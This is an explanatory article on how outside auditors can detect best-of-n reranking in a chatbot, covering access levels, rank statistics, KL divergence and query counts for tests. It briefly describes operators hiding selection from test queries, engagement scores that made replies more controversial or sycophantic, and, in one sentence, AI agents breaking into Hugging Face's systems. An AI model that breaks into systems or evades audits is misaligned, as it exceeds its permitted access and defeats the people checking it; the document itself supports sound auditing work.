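# Detecting Best-of-n Selection from a Chatbot's Outputs

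## What best-of-n selection is and what an outsider can see

In best-of-n selection, also called reranking, a chatbot's operator draws n candidate replies to one prompt, scores each, and shows the user only the highest scorer. The candidates usually differ because the model assigns probabilities to possible next words and the software picks among them at random. The score most often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict people's judgements or behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method needs no extra training and that an operator can add it to almost any model.

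The chat window doesn't show whether a reply was chosen from several candidates. Whether an outsider can still find out depends mostly on statistics and on what else they can access.

### One reply, step by step

Suppose a user types that work was awful today and that they may quit. The operator has set n to 4, so the system runs the model four times on the same conversation. The model produces a sympathetic reply, a practical checklist, a blunt warning about rent, and a sympathetic reply that ends in a question. The reward model in this example estimates the chance that the user will write back, and it scores the replies 0.58, 0.31, 0.44 and 0.72, in that order. The system shows the user only the fourth reply, which scored highest, and logs or discards the other three.

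Sparrow, a research chatbot from DeepMind, worked much like this with eight candidates. As *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes it, the model wrote four answers straight from the dialogue and four more with search results in hand. Two reward models then scored all eight, one for how much people would prefer the reply and one for whether it kept to a set of rules, and the top combined score won. The ranking thereby also settled whether the user got an answer with cited evidence. (Strictly, half of Sparrow's candidates had a different input from the other half, which stretches the definition a little.)

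*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of best-of-n selection. For a prompt x, the procedure draws n independent responses y₁, …, yₙ from a reference model, computes the reward r(x, yₖ) of each, and returns the one with the largest reward. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference model. The reference model of a live chatbot is therefore the same system, with the same weights, instructions and settings, replying with a single draw without selection.

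The selected reply is always one that the reference model could have written on a single draw, so no individual reply can show that selection took place. An outsider can detect selection only from frequencies across many replies.

Two other techniques can push replies in the same direction. An operator can train the model on the score, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its word probabilities. High-scoring replies then become more common, so a single draw is enough. An operator can also add a hidden prompt (also called a system prompt), which contains instructions the user does not see, such as "be warm and end with a question". This changes the model's input but not its weights. Selection changes neither, because it happens after the replies are written. It requires generating n times as much text for every reply, but it is quick to set up, which is why Irvine,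 Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used an engagement score this way "instead of updating chatbot model parameters". An operator can use all three techniques at once.

### Why anyone outside would care

If the score predicts how users will react, the product optimises for those reactions, even when nobody trained the underlying model to do so. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows more generally that selection makes a trait more common when that trait is over-represented among high-scoring responses. The operator need not have had the trait in mind.

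The effect of best-of-n selection can depend heavily on how candidates are scored. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), from Meta and New York University, drew 20 candidates per turn from BlenderBot, a public chatbot with about 3 billion parameters, and ranked them with classifiers trained on real users' reactions. When the classifier predicted whether the user would reply at all, 24.5% of the selected responses were controversial and 12.5% were unfriendly, compared with 17.0% and 9.0% for the ordinary chatbot. Human judges did not like the selected responses any better than the ordinary ones. When the classifier instead predicted whether the user would send a joyful reply of at least five words, only 8.5% of the selected responses were controversial and 6.0% were unfriendly.

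The weights were the same throughout. As a control, Pang and colleagues also ranked candidates by the model's own probabilities and got 16.0% controversial and 7.0% unfriendly replies, so drawing 20 replies and picking one does not by itself cause the problem. A language model labelled the replies, though its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. BlenderBot is very small by current standards, and the exact percentages probably do not carry over to today's systems, but their dependence on the score used for ranking very likely does.

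Operators may have a reason to use predictions of user reactions for ranking rather than training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in production, describes models that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. The developers found these predictions too easy to game as a direct training target. For example, users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common. So the developers used the predictions as additional scores for ranking sampled replies. This is evidence that such scores exist in industry, but not that users saw the top-ranked replies, because teams also rank samples to choose training examples.

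The party that selects the outputs may not be the one that made the model. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that uses customer feedback to improve a third party's in-car assistant. The manufacturer can reach the model only through an API, an interface through which one program sends prompts to another and gets text back. Even an honest and complete account of training from the model's developer would then contain nothing about the selection.

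### Four levels of access

What an auditor can conclude depends heavily on what they can see besides the replies. Four levels matter for this problem.

1. Replies only. The auditor sends prompts and reads what comes back.
2. Replies plus an unselected version of the same model. The auditor can also draw as many single-draw replies to each prompt as the budget allows.
3. Replies plus the score. The auditor can run the operator's reward model, or a good copy of it, on any reply.
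4. Operator logs. The auditor can read the discarded candidates, their scores, the value of n and the hidden prompt.

These do not exactly match the standard terms. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (inputs and outputs), grey-box access (some internal information), white-box access (everything inside the model, including weights) and outside-the-box access (code, documentation, deployment details). White-box access is the most useful kind for most questions about a model, but it is nearly useless on its own for detecting selection, which happens in the serving software and leaves no trace in the weights. An auditor who also knows the hidden prompt and the sampling settings can use the weights to build the reference model.

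Reading the logs would directly settle whether a chatbot uses best-of-n selection. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys someone else's model normally holds the serving logs, the system prompts in force, and the configuration that ties the components together. In their scheme, an outside regulator has inputs, outputs, timing and other visible behaviour, and needs the operator's cooperation for anything more.

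Response time is weak evidence of best-of-n selection. Generating four replies takes more work than generating one, but *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* (2025) notes that a server can generate them in parallel, so response time grows only modestly with n. An operator who scores whole replies does have to wait for the candidates to finish before showing the first word. That delay might be a hint, but a busy server can also cause one.

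Another weakness of replies-only access is that the operator can treat the auditor differently from other users. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of providers that secretly swap one model for another, describes a provider that recognises test queries and routes them to the genuine model, and one that mixes outputs from several models to blur the signal. An operator could hide best-of-n selection in similar ways, by setting n to 1 for queries it suspects are tests or by using selection in only a fraction of conversations.

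Outsiders mostly have the lowest level of access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access to the most advanced systems often stops at a black-box API and remains at the developer's discretion. Even a serious incident may not change that much. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts this case and uses simulated audits to examine whether more queries or computing power can make up for poor access. In these simulations, queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring a gap between two groups, while access was decisive for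 catching a developer who reports the response to a different input. These trade-offs are a poor guide to detecting best-of-n selection, because none of the tasks involves reranking and the higher levels of access in the paper concern the model's hidden layers, which a reranker leaves unchanged.

### The vocabulary of testing

Testing a chatbot for selection is much like testing a coin. Suppose a stranger behind a screen flips a coin and calls out the results. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair and the stranger reports every flip. The auditor fixes a rule in advance, such as listening to 20 results and raising an alarm at 15 or more heads. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 flips with probability 21,700/1,048,576, or about 2.1%. This is the false positive rate, the share of audits that raise an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. Lowering the threshold to 14 heads would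 raise the rate to 5.8%, slightly above the 5% limit that many researchers accept.

Now suppose the stranger cheats by flipping twice for each call and announcing heads if either flip lands heads. This is best-of-2 selection with heads as the higher score. The stranger now announces tails only if both flips land tails, so the probability of heads rises from p = 1/2 under the reference model to q = 3/4 in the results the auditor hears. At q = 3/4, the rule raises an alarm in 61.7% of audits, which is the test's power, and misses the cheating in the rest. If the stranger cheats on only one call in five, heads comes up 55% of the time and the power falls to 5.5%, so the absence of an alarm is almost no evidence that the stranger is honest.

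To use a coin test, the auditor has to turn each chatbot reply into a yes-or-no result, such as whether it ends in a question. The auditor also has to estimate the baseline probability, which is not one half as it would be for a fair coin. *KBF* (2026), a method for checking which model an API really serves, first tests the reference model against itself and takes the null probability from a cautious bound on the result. It then decides each audit with a one-sided coin test like the one above, at a 5% false positive rate.

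Three more terms recur.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, q, is from another, p. Beirami and colleagues define it as the average of log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q, using natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. For the cheating stranger, the divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173, or about 0.131 nats. A stranger who flipped a hundred times per call would almost always announce heads, and the divergence would be about 0.693 nats, the largest that selection can produce from a fair coin.

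Temperature is a sampling setting that sharpens or flattens the model's next-word probabilities. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two possible next words have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, they become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and roughly 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. Temperature affects each word as the model writes, whereas best-of-n selection is made among finished replies.

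Rank, or score quantile, is the share of the reference model's replies to the same prompt that score below a given reply. If an auditor draws 50 reference replies and 45 of them score below the reply that the service sent, its estimated rank is 0.9. Raw scores are hard to compare across prompts, since a joke and a tax question may have quite different typical scores, and ranks remove that problem. Schweisthal and colleagues show that estimating a rank takes no access to the model's probabilities, only samples and a way to score them. It does take both, however. An auditor with the score but no reference model knows that a reply got 0.72 and has no idea whether that is unusual. (Some definitions, including the one that Shapira and colleagues use, count ties as well, which matters mainly when a model often repeats itself.)

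### Whether anyone has run the test

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a live chatbot for best-of-n selection. The evidence comes from probability theory and from tests for related hidden settings.

The most closely related work is probably the test by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which compares a remote service's replies with those of an authentic copy that the auditor runs locally. They tried it on compressed models, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts and substitution of a different model. Older work recovers sampling settings. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) first sends the same prompt repeatedly to see whether the reply ever changes, which separates random sampling from methods that always give the same text. *Trust from afar* treats checking a remote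 model as a hypothesis test and counts the queries needed to detect altered versions of GPT-2, a small older model. The choice of prompts mattered more there than the kind of alteration, which suggests that the success of an audit for selection would also depend on the auditor's prompts.

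## Theory: how selection changes the replies

Best-of-n selection makes high-scoring replies more common and low-scoring replies rarer. The size of the change depends on n and on how the score ranks the replies, but not on the score's units. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves the winner the same. So does any other change that keeps the order. An auditor can therefore replace scores with ranks, which run from 0 to 1 for every prompt, without losing any information that affects the selection.

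### The ranks of selected replies

Suppose for now that the reference model has a huge number of possible replies to a prompt, that each is very unlikely, and that no two have the same score. A reply's rank is the share of the model's replies that score below it. If we draw one reply at random, the chance that its rank is below 0.1 is one in ten, the chance that it is below 0.5 is one in two, and in general the chance that it is below u is u. The rank therefore has a uniform distribution, whichever prompt and score we use.

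Now let the system draw n candidates and keep the best. The winner's rank is below u only if every candidate's rank is below u. The draws are independent, so the chance of that is u multiplied by itself n times, or u^n. The slope of this curve is the density, which shows how common each rank is among the winners:

density of the winner's rank = n·u^(n−1)

With n = 4, the density is 4u³, which is 0.5 in the middle of the range and 4 at the top. Only 6.25% of selected replies (0.5^4) come from the lower half of the ranks, while 34% come from the top tenth. The average rank is the integral of u × n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which equals n/(n+1). For n = 4 this is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for single draws.

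Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, state the same result for whole replies: selection multiplies the reference probability of each reply by n·u^(n−1), where u is the reply's rank. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identify the score distributions for which training on the score, with a limit on KL divergence, would produce exactly the same curve, so the curve alone is not conclusive evidence of best-of-n selection.

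The average rank is also the win rate, the chance that a selected reply outscores a fresh single draw from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues give a simple argument that it should be n/(n+1). If n + 1 replies are drawn from the reference model, n go to the selecting system and one is set aside as the single draw. The best reply is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it is among the selecting system's n with probability n/(n+1). At n = 4, the selected reply wins four times out of five. If ties are possible and count as half a win, n/(n+1) becomes an upper limit. With only two equally likely replies, for example, the win rate never exceeds 0.75 however large n gets, because the reference model also produces the better reply half the time.

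Selection raises the whole distribution of scores. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that no quantile of the score goes down. For instance, the median rank rises from 0.5 to 0.84 at n = 4 and to 0.96 at n = 16.

The results above apply to the operator's own score. An outsider without the score has to watch some visible trait, such as whether a reply ends in a question, and selection can affect a trait much less than it affects the score. If t(u) is the share of reference replies at rank u that have the trait, then the trait's overall frequency without selection is the plain average of t(u) over all ranks. Selection changes this to an average weighted by n·u^(n−1).

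Suppose 10% of the lowest-ranked replies end in a question, 30% of the highest-ranked ones do, and the share rises in a straight line in between. The reference model then ends 20% of its replies with a question. Best-of-4 selection raises this to 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 26%. Best-of-16 raises it to 28.8%, and it cannot exceed 30% for any n. If the trait is unrelated to the score, t(u) is flat and selection does not change the frequency, so an auditor who tests such a trait could miss even very heavy selection.

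### Exact probabilities when replies repeat

The smooth curve is no longer exact for prompts with only a few likely answers. To handle this case, Beirami and colleagues divide a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible reply, ordered from the lowest score on the left to the highest on the right. Each segment is as long as its reply's probability. Drawing one reply is then equivalent to picking a random point on the line and taking the reply whose segment contains it. Best-of-n selection is equivalent to picking n random points and using the one furthest to the right.

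The rightmost dart lands to the left of a point b with probability b^n. If a reply's segment runs from a to b, its probability after selection is therefore

q = b^n − a^n

Here b is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than this reply, and a is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The formula assumes that different replies have different scores.

Beirami and colleagues use a model with three possible replies as an illustration. From worst to best, the replies have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the segments end at 0.3, 0.9 and 1. For n = 4:

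- worst reply: 0.3^4 = 0.008
- middle reply: 0.9^4 − 0.3^4 = 0.648
- best reply: 1 − 0.9^4 = 0.344

At n = 4, the worst reply has almost disappeared, the best is 3.4 times as common as it was without selection, and the middle one has barely changed. As n grows, the middle reply's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.72 at n = 2, then falls to 0.59 at n = 5 and 0.19 at n = 16. An auditor who tracked only the most common reply would see almost no change at n = 5, even though the best reply's probability had risen from 0.10 to 0.41.

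The win rate in this example is about 0.72 at n = 4, well short of the limit of 0.8, because ties are common. (To compute it, give each reply the midpoint of its segment as its average rank: 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95. The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 for this example, which does not match its own definition.)

### How far the whole distribution moves

KL divergence puts a single number on the total change, and that number bears directly on how many queries a test needs. The rank curve gives it in a few lines. At rank u, selection multiplies the probability of a reply by n·u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) over selected replies:

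KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

The average of ln u under the density n·u^(n−1) is −1/n. Therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n replies from the chatbot's ordinary replies, ln n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.19 nats at n = 2, 0.64 at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. Each doubling of n adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post about the effects of optimising an imperfect score, notes that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates.

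The OpenAI post gives the formula for distributions in which no single outcome has a probability above zero. Real chatbots don't meet this condition, because every reply they can write has some probability. Many papers nevertheless used the formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound.

The dart picture explains why. Selection pushes the winning dart to the right, even within each segment. In the example with three replies, a winning dart that hits the middle segment is more likely to land near 0.9 than near 0.3. The formula counts this part of the shift, but a reader cannot see it because every point in that segment stands for the same text. This is an example of the data processing inequality: merging outcomes can shrink the divergence between two distributions but cannot increase it. Mroueh uses this principle to extend the bound to cases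 where several replies have the same score. He also shows that the formula is exact if each reply has its own score and the distribution of scores is continuous and has no flat stretches.

The formula can give a value far above the true divergence. Beirami and colleagues' simplest example has two equally likely replies, one of which scores higher, so it is equivalent to the cheating stranger's coin. At n = 2, the true divergence is 0.131 nats, as before, and the formula gives 0.193. At n = 16, the true divergence is very close to its limit of ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), reached when the system always serves the better reply, while the formula gives 1.84 and keeps growing with n. In the three-reply example at n = 4, the true divergence is 0.45 nats and the formula gives 0.64.

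More generally, if the best possible reply has probability p, the divergence levels off at ln(1/p), though it can rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues plot the divergence for a model with five possible replies, where the best has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At moderate n, the system nearly always returns the second-best reply, and the divergence stays near ln 4, or 1.39 nats. It starts to climb again only at around n = 10,000, when there are enough candidates for the best reply to turn up among them.

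For long, varied replies, the formula is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared reference probabilities. That sum is the chance that two unselected replies to the same prompt are identical. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the error at n = 4 is at most 0.0024 nats, compared with a total of 0.64. At n = 16 it is at most 0.048, compared with a total of 1.84. An auditor with an unselected version of the model can estimate this chance by sending the same prompt many times and counting repeats.

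Beirami and colleagues also tested the formula on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model. They picked four prompts by hand, including "What is the capital of France?" and a request for three tips for staying healthy. They scored the replies first by the model's own log-probability and then by brevity. For the two prompts whose answers varied least, including the question about France, the formula gave much too high a value even at n of about 20. Four hand-picked prompts do not show how common the problem is, but it seems safe to conclude that audit prompts should allow varied answers. If nearly all candidates say "Paris", the reranker has almost nothing to choose from, and the served replies look much like single draws.

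Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n selection achieves nearly the highest win rate that any reweighting of the reference model can reach at the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where it is still below one percentage point. An operator who wants its replies to win a given share of comparisons, as judged by its own score, can hardly do so with a smaller overall shift, so by this measure best-of-n selection is about as hard to detect as an improvement of its size can be. It may still be easy to detect in a particular trait if that trait closely tracks the score.

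### A ceiling on how common an outcome can become

The density n·u^(n−1) is at most n, so selection can make a reply at most n times as likely as it was before. The same limit applies to any group of replies, such as all those that contain a compliment.

There is a slightly tighter limit, and it does not depend on the score at all. The system can serve a reply with a compliment only if at least one of the n candidates contains one. If a single draw contains one with probability p, the chance that none of the candidates does is (1 − p)^n. The frequency q in the served replies therefore satisfies

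q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n

It reaches this ceiling only if every reply with the outcome outscores every reply without it. For an outcome at 1% in the reference model, the ceiling at n = 16 is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. Some other values:

| Frequency in the reference model | Ceiling at n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 18.5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
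| 20% | 36.0% | 59.0% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Selection can eliminate an outcome only when at least one of the n candidates lacks it, so q also has a lower bound of p^n. An outcome found in 90% of single draws still appears in at least 65.6% of the replies at n = 4.

The ceiling is mostly useful for ruling selection out. Suppose an outcome has a frequency of 1% in the reference model and appears in 30% of the live service's replies. Solving the inequality for n gives n ≥ ln(0.7)/ln(0.99) ≈ 35.5, so selection would need at least 36 candidates per reply to produce this rise. An auditor who thinks 36 candidates would be too expensive for the operator can conclude that something else probably caused at least part of the rise. A hidden prompt, for example, has no such limit and can raise an outcome from 1% to nearly 100%. A rise that stays under the ceiling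 is compatible with selection but is only weak evidence for it, since many other changes could produce the same rise.

The argument depends on a good estimate of p, which is hard to get when the outcome is rare. If the true frequency were 2% instead of 1%, the ceiling at n = 16 would be 28% instead of 15%. The argument also rules out only a particular combination of reference model and n. If the auditor has the wrong reference model, the calculation does not apply to the service.

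The ceiling is otherwise quite robust. It holds for averages over a set of prompts, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^n flattens as p grows, so frequencies that vary from prompt to prompt allow a smaller rise than equal frequencies with the same average. It holds for any way of choosing among the n candidates, including a person picking a favourite. It also holds when the operator adds random noise to the scores before picking the winner. *ExpBoN* (2026) analyses a version of this method and proves that no reply becomes more than n times as likely and that the KL divergence is at most ln n.

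Selecting in the middle of a reply can break the limits that hold for selecting among finished replies. In blockwise best-of-n, the system writes n versions of a short stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that this multiplies the usual bound on the KL divergence by the average number of blocks. With four blocks and n = 4, the bound is 2.5 nats instead of 0.64. Each block can multiply a probability by up to 4, so a complete reply can become up to 256 times as likely. An auditor who rules out best-of-4 selection among finished replies therefore hasn't ruled out a system that picks the best of four candidates for each paragraph.

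### Diversity can fall or rise

It is tempting to look for selection by checking whether the replies to one prompt are unusually alike. That works in some cases. Suppose the reference model has N equally likely replies. Two single draws match with probability 1/N. After selection, the reply at rank u has probability n·u^(n−1)/N. The chance that two selected replies match is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, and for large N this comes to

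(1/N) × n²/(2n − 1)

The chance of a match thus goes up by a factor of n²/(2n − 1), which is 2.3 at n = 4 and 8.3 at n = 16. The same factor appears in Mroueh's bounds on the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence. The order of a Rényi divergence determines how much weight large probability ratios get. At order 2, his bound for best-of-n selection is the logarithm of n²/(2n − 1). As the order goes to infinity, the bound becomes ln n, which means that no reply can become more than n times as likely.

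The increase in exact matches may be hard to notice in practice. With 1,000 equally likely replies, best-of-4 selection raises the chance that two replies match from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 438. An auditor who collects 20 replies has 190 pairs to compare, and should expect 0.19 matches without selection and 0.43 with it. Most audits of that size would have no matches in either case.

If one answer dominates, selection can make the replies more or less varied, depending on which answer scores higher. Suppose the model answers a question with "no" 80% of the time and "yes" 20% of the time, and "yes" scores higher. At n = 4 the system serves "yes" unless all four candidates are "no", so the frequency of "yes" rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. This makes the replies more varied. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, rises from 0.50 to 0.68 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers,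 and the chance that two replies agree falls from 68% to 52%.

If "no" scores higher instead, with the same model and n, "yes" nearly vanishes and the entropy drops from 0.50 to 0.01. When "yes" scores higher, the entropy rises until n = 3, then falls to 0.13 by n = 16, when 97% of the replies are "yes".

The variety an auditor finds also depends on whether they compare replies to one prompt or replies to different prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They drew 16 replies to each of 500 prompts, mainly from versions of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and measured how much the replies differed in wording and meaning. Training on a reward model greatly reduced variety within a prompt and reduced it less across prompts. Low variety within a prompt can therefore also result from ordinary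 training on a score, or from a lower temperature.

Comparing replies across prompts is probably even less informative. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) uses best-of-n selection, mostly with two or four candidates, to repair damage from watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as machine-written. It measures variety with the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, and finds that selection preserved or increased variety across the whole dataset. This is unsurprising, because most of the variety in a dataset comes from differences in what the prompts are about, and selecting among replies to each prompt can hardly remove that.

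### Redrawing until a reply is good enough

An operator can also select replies by score without fixing the number of candidates. In threshold rejection, the system draws and scores replies one at a time until one reaches a set threshold, then serves that reply. Beirami and colleagues call this "rewind-and-repeat" and compare it with best-of-n selection.

Let w be the share of reference replies that reach the bar. Every reply below the bar gets probability zero, and every other reply becomes 1/w times as likely. The ranks of the served replies are therefore uniform between 1 − w and 1, whereas under best-of-n selection the density of ranks rises across the whole range from 0 to 1. Two replies that reach the bar also keep their relative odds whatever their scores, but best-of-n selection makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other.

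The system needs 1/w draws on average, the win rate is 1 − w/2, and the KL divergence is ln(1/w). OpenAI's post gives the same expression for the divergence in the general case of taking the first sample that falls in a chosen set.

Threshold rejection averages four draws per reply, the same number as best-of-4 selection, when the bar is set so that a quarter of replies pass. Its win rate is then higher, at 0.875 instead of 0.8, but it also changes the distribution more, with a divergence of 1.39 nats instead of at most 0.64. If the operator lowers the bar to w = 0.4, both methods have a win rate of 0.8. Threshold rejection then needs only 2.5 draws on average, but its divergence is still higher, at 0.92 nats.

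Threshold rejection can also raise an outcome's frequency above the ceiling for best-of-n selection. Suppose an outcome appears in 1% of draws, and a reply passes the threshold if and only if it has that outcome. Every returned reply then has the outcome, and each takes 100 draws on average. Best-of-100 selection could raise the outcome's frequency to 63% at most.

An auditor who can estimate ranks should be able to tell best-of-n selection from a score threshold on a single prompt. If a quarter of replies pass the threshold, no served reply has a rank below 0.75, whereas with best-of-4 selection 32% do (0.75^4). Pooling many prompts makes the two methods harder to tell apart, because the operator would normally set the threshold as a raw score, and the share of replies that reach it varies from prompt to prompt. Nearly every reply might pass on an easy prompt, but only the top few percent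 on a hard one. With a threshold, the served ranks on each prompt are spread evenly between that prompt's cutoff rank and 1, so the pooled histogram rises towards the top, much like the one that best-of-n selection produces.

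## Theory: how many queries a test needs

An auditor who knows the operator's score and has the reference model can detect best-of-4 selection with about nine queries. With weaker tools, detection can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and without any score it is close to impossible for long replies. The counts below are worked examples for a test with a 1% false positive rate and 90% power. They assume that replies are independent and that the operator treats the auditor like any other user.

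### The best case

Suppose the auditor can compute the exact rank u of each served reply. Without selection, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under best-of-n selection, its density is n·u^(n−1). The evidence from m replies is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed ranks with selection divided by their probability without it:

n^m × (u₁ × u₂ × … × u_m)^(n−1)

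The data enter only through the product of the ranks. It is easier to work with the sum of their logarithms:

S = −ln u₁ − ln u₂ − … − ln u_m

A small S means high ranks, which are strong evidence of selection. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is large has at least as much power as any other test with the same false positive rate. Here, that test raises an alarm when S is below a threshold. The threshold is the same for every n, so the auditor can run the most powerful test without knowing how many candidates the operator draws.

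To find the threshold, we need the distribution of S, the sum of m terms of the form −ln u. A term exceeds x exactly when u is below e^(−x), which has probability e^(−x) without selection and e^(−nx) with it. Each term therefore averages 1 without selection and 1/n with it. S follows a Gamma distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and selection shrinks its scale by a factor of n.

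With nine queries, S averages 9 when there is no selection and falls below 3.51 in 1% of audits, so 3.51 is the threshold. Under best-of-4 selection, S averages 2.25 and falls below 3.51 in 94% of audits. Eight queries would give 89% power, just short of the target. The same calculation gives 30 queries for n = 2, five for n = 8 and three for n = 16.

For example, suppose nine served replies have ranks of 0.95, 0.62, 0.88, 0.79, 0.97, 0.45, 0.91, 0.83 and 0.70. Then S is 2.36, and a service without selection would produce a sum that low in only about one audit in 1,300, even though no single rank is remarkable and one is in the lower half.

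A stricter test doesn't need many more queries. A regulator who screens many services might want a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which takes 17 queries instead of 9 when n = 4.

These counts are the same for every chatbot, prompt and score, as long as ties are rare. Erich Lehmann showed why in 1953, as van Zwet (2011) explains in *Remembering Erich Lehmann*. An increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change their ranks, so the rank of the best of n draws has the same distribution whatever the original distribution of scores. Before his work, statisticians had thought it hopeless to compute the power of rank tests for a fixed sample size. They still call the distribution of the best of several draws "Lehmann's alternative", as Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023) note in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*.

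### A shortcut through the KL divergence

*Finite-Length Bounds on Hypothesis Testing Subject to Vanishing Type I Error Restrictions* (Espinosa, Silva and Piantanida, 2021) sets out Stein's lemma, which links these counts to the KL divergence for a test between two known distributions. If the auditor fixes the false positive rate, the chance of a miss shrinks roughly like e^(−mD) as the number of samples m grows, where D is the KL divergence of the reference distribution from the served one. If the auditor fixes the power instead, the false positive rate shrinks in the same way, with the divergence taken in the other direction.

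For best-of-n selection, the chance of a miss shrinks at a rate of n − 1 − ln n per query. The chance of a false positive shrinks at a rate of ln n − (n − 1)/n, the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection. For n = 4, these rates are 1.61 and 0.64, so each extra query cuts the chance of a miss about fivefold but doesn't quite halve the chance of a false positive. Most of the queries are therefore needed to avoid false positives.

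Setting e^(−0.64m) equal to 1% gives m ≈ 7 for n = 4, compared with the exact answer of 9. For n = 2, the shortcut gives 24 instead of 30. Espinosa and colleagues also quote Strassen's finite-sample correction, which raises the two estimates to about 10 and 34, slightly too high. The shortcut is accurate enough for planning an audit but not for setting a threshold.

The usual asymptotic formula can fail badly when one kind of error matters much more than the other. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the example of two coins, one that never lands heads and one that lands heads with a small probability ε. If the coin that can land heads has a small prior probability α, around 1/ε flips are enough, because a single head identifies it. If the never-heads coin has the prior probability α instead, the number is larger by a factor of about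 ln(1/α). The formula gives the larger number in both cases.

Under threshold rejection, the system redraws until a reply scores high enough. If a quarter of replies pass, every served reply has a rank of at least 0.75. Without selection, four replies in a row would rank that high in only 0.4% of audits, so an auditor who knows the cutoff needs only four queries, and the test always detects the method. A single reply ranked below 0.75 rules out threshold rejection at that cutoff.

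### Estimating ranks from a few reference replies

In practice the auditor has to estimate ranks by drawing reference replies. At minimum, this takes one reference reply per prompt. The auditor sends a prompt to the live service, draws a reply to the same prompt from the reference model, and checks which scores higher. Without selection, the served reply scores higher half the time. Under best-of-n selection, it scores higher n/(n+1) of the time, which is 80% for n = 4.

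This is a coin test with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. The usual normal approximation gives

m ≈ [(2.33 × 0.5 + 1.28 × 0.4) / 0.3]² ≈ 31

where 2.33 and 1.28 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to a 1% false positive rate and 90% power. The exact number is 35, because an auditor can only count whole wins. For n = 2 the approximation gives about 112.

Identical replies weaken the test slightly. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n − 1)/2 times the chance that two unselected replies are identical. If that chance is 1%, the win rate at n = 4 is at least 78.5%, and the approximate number of queries needed rises from 31 to at most 35.

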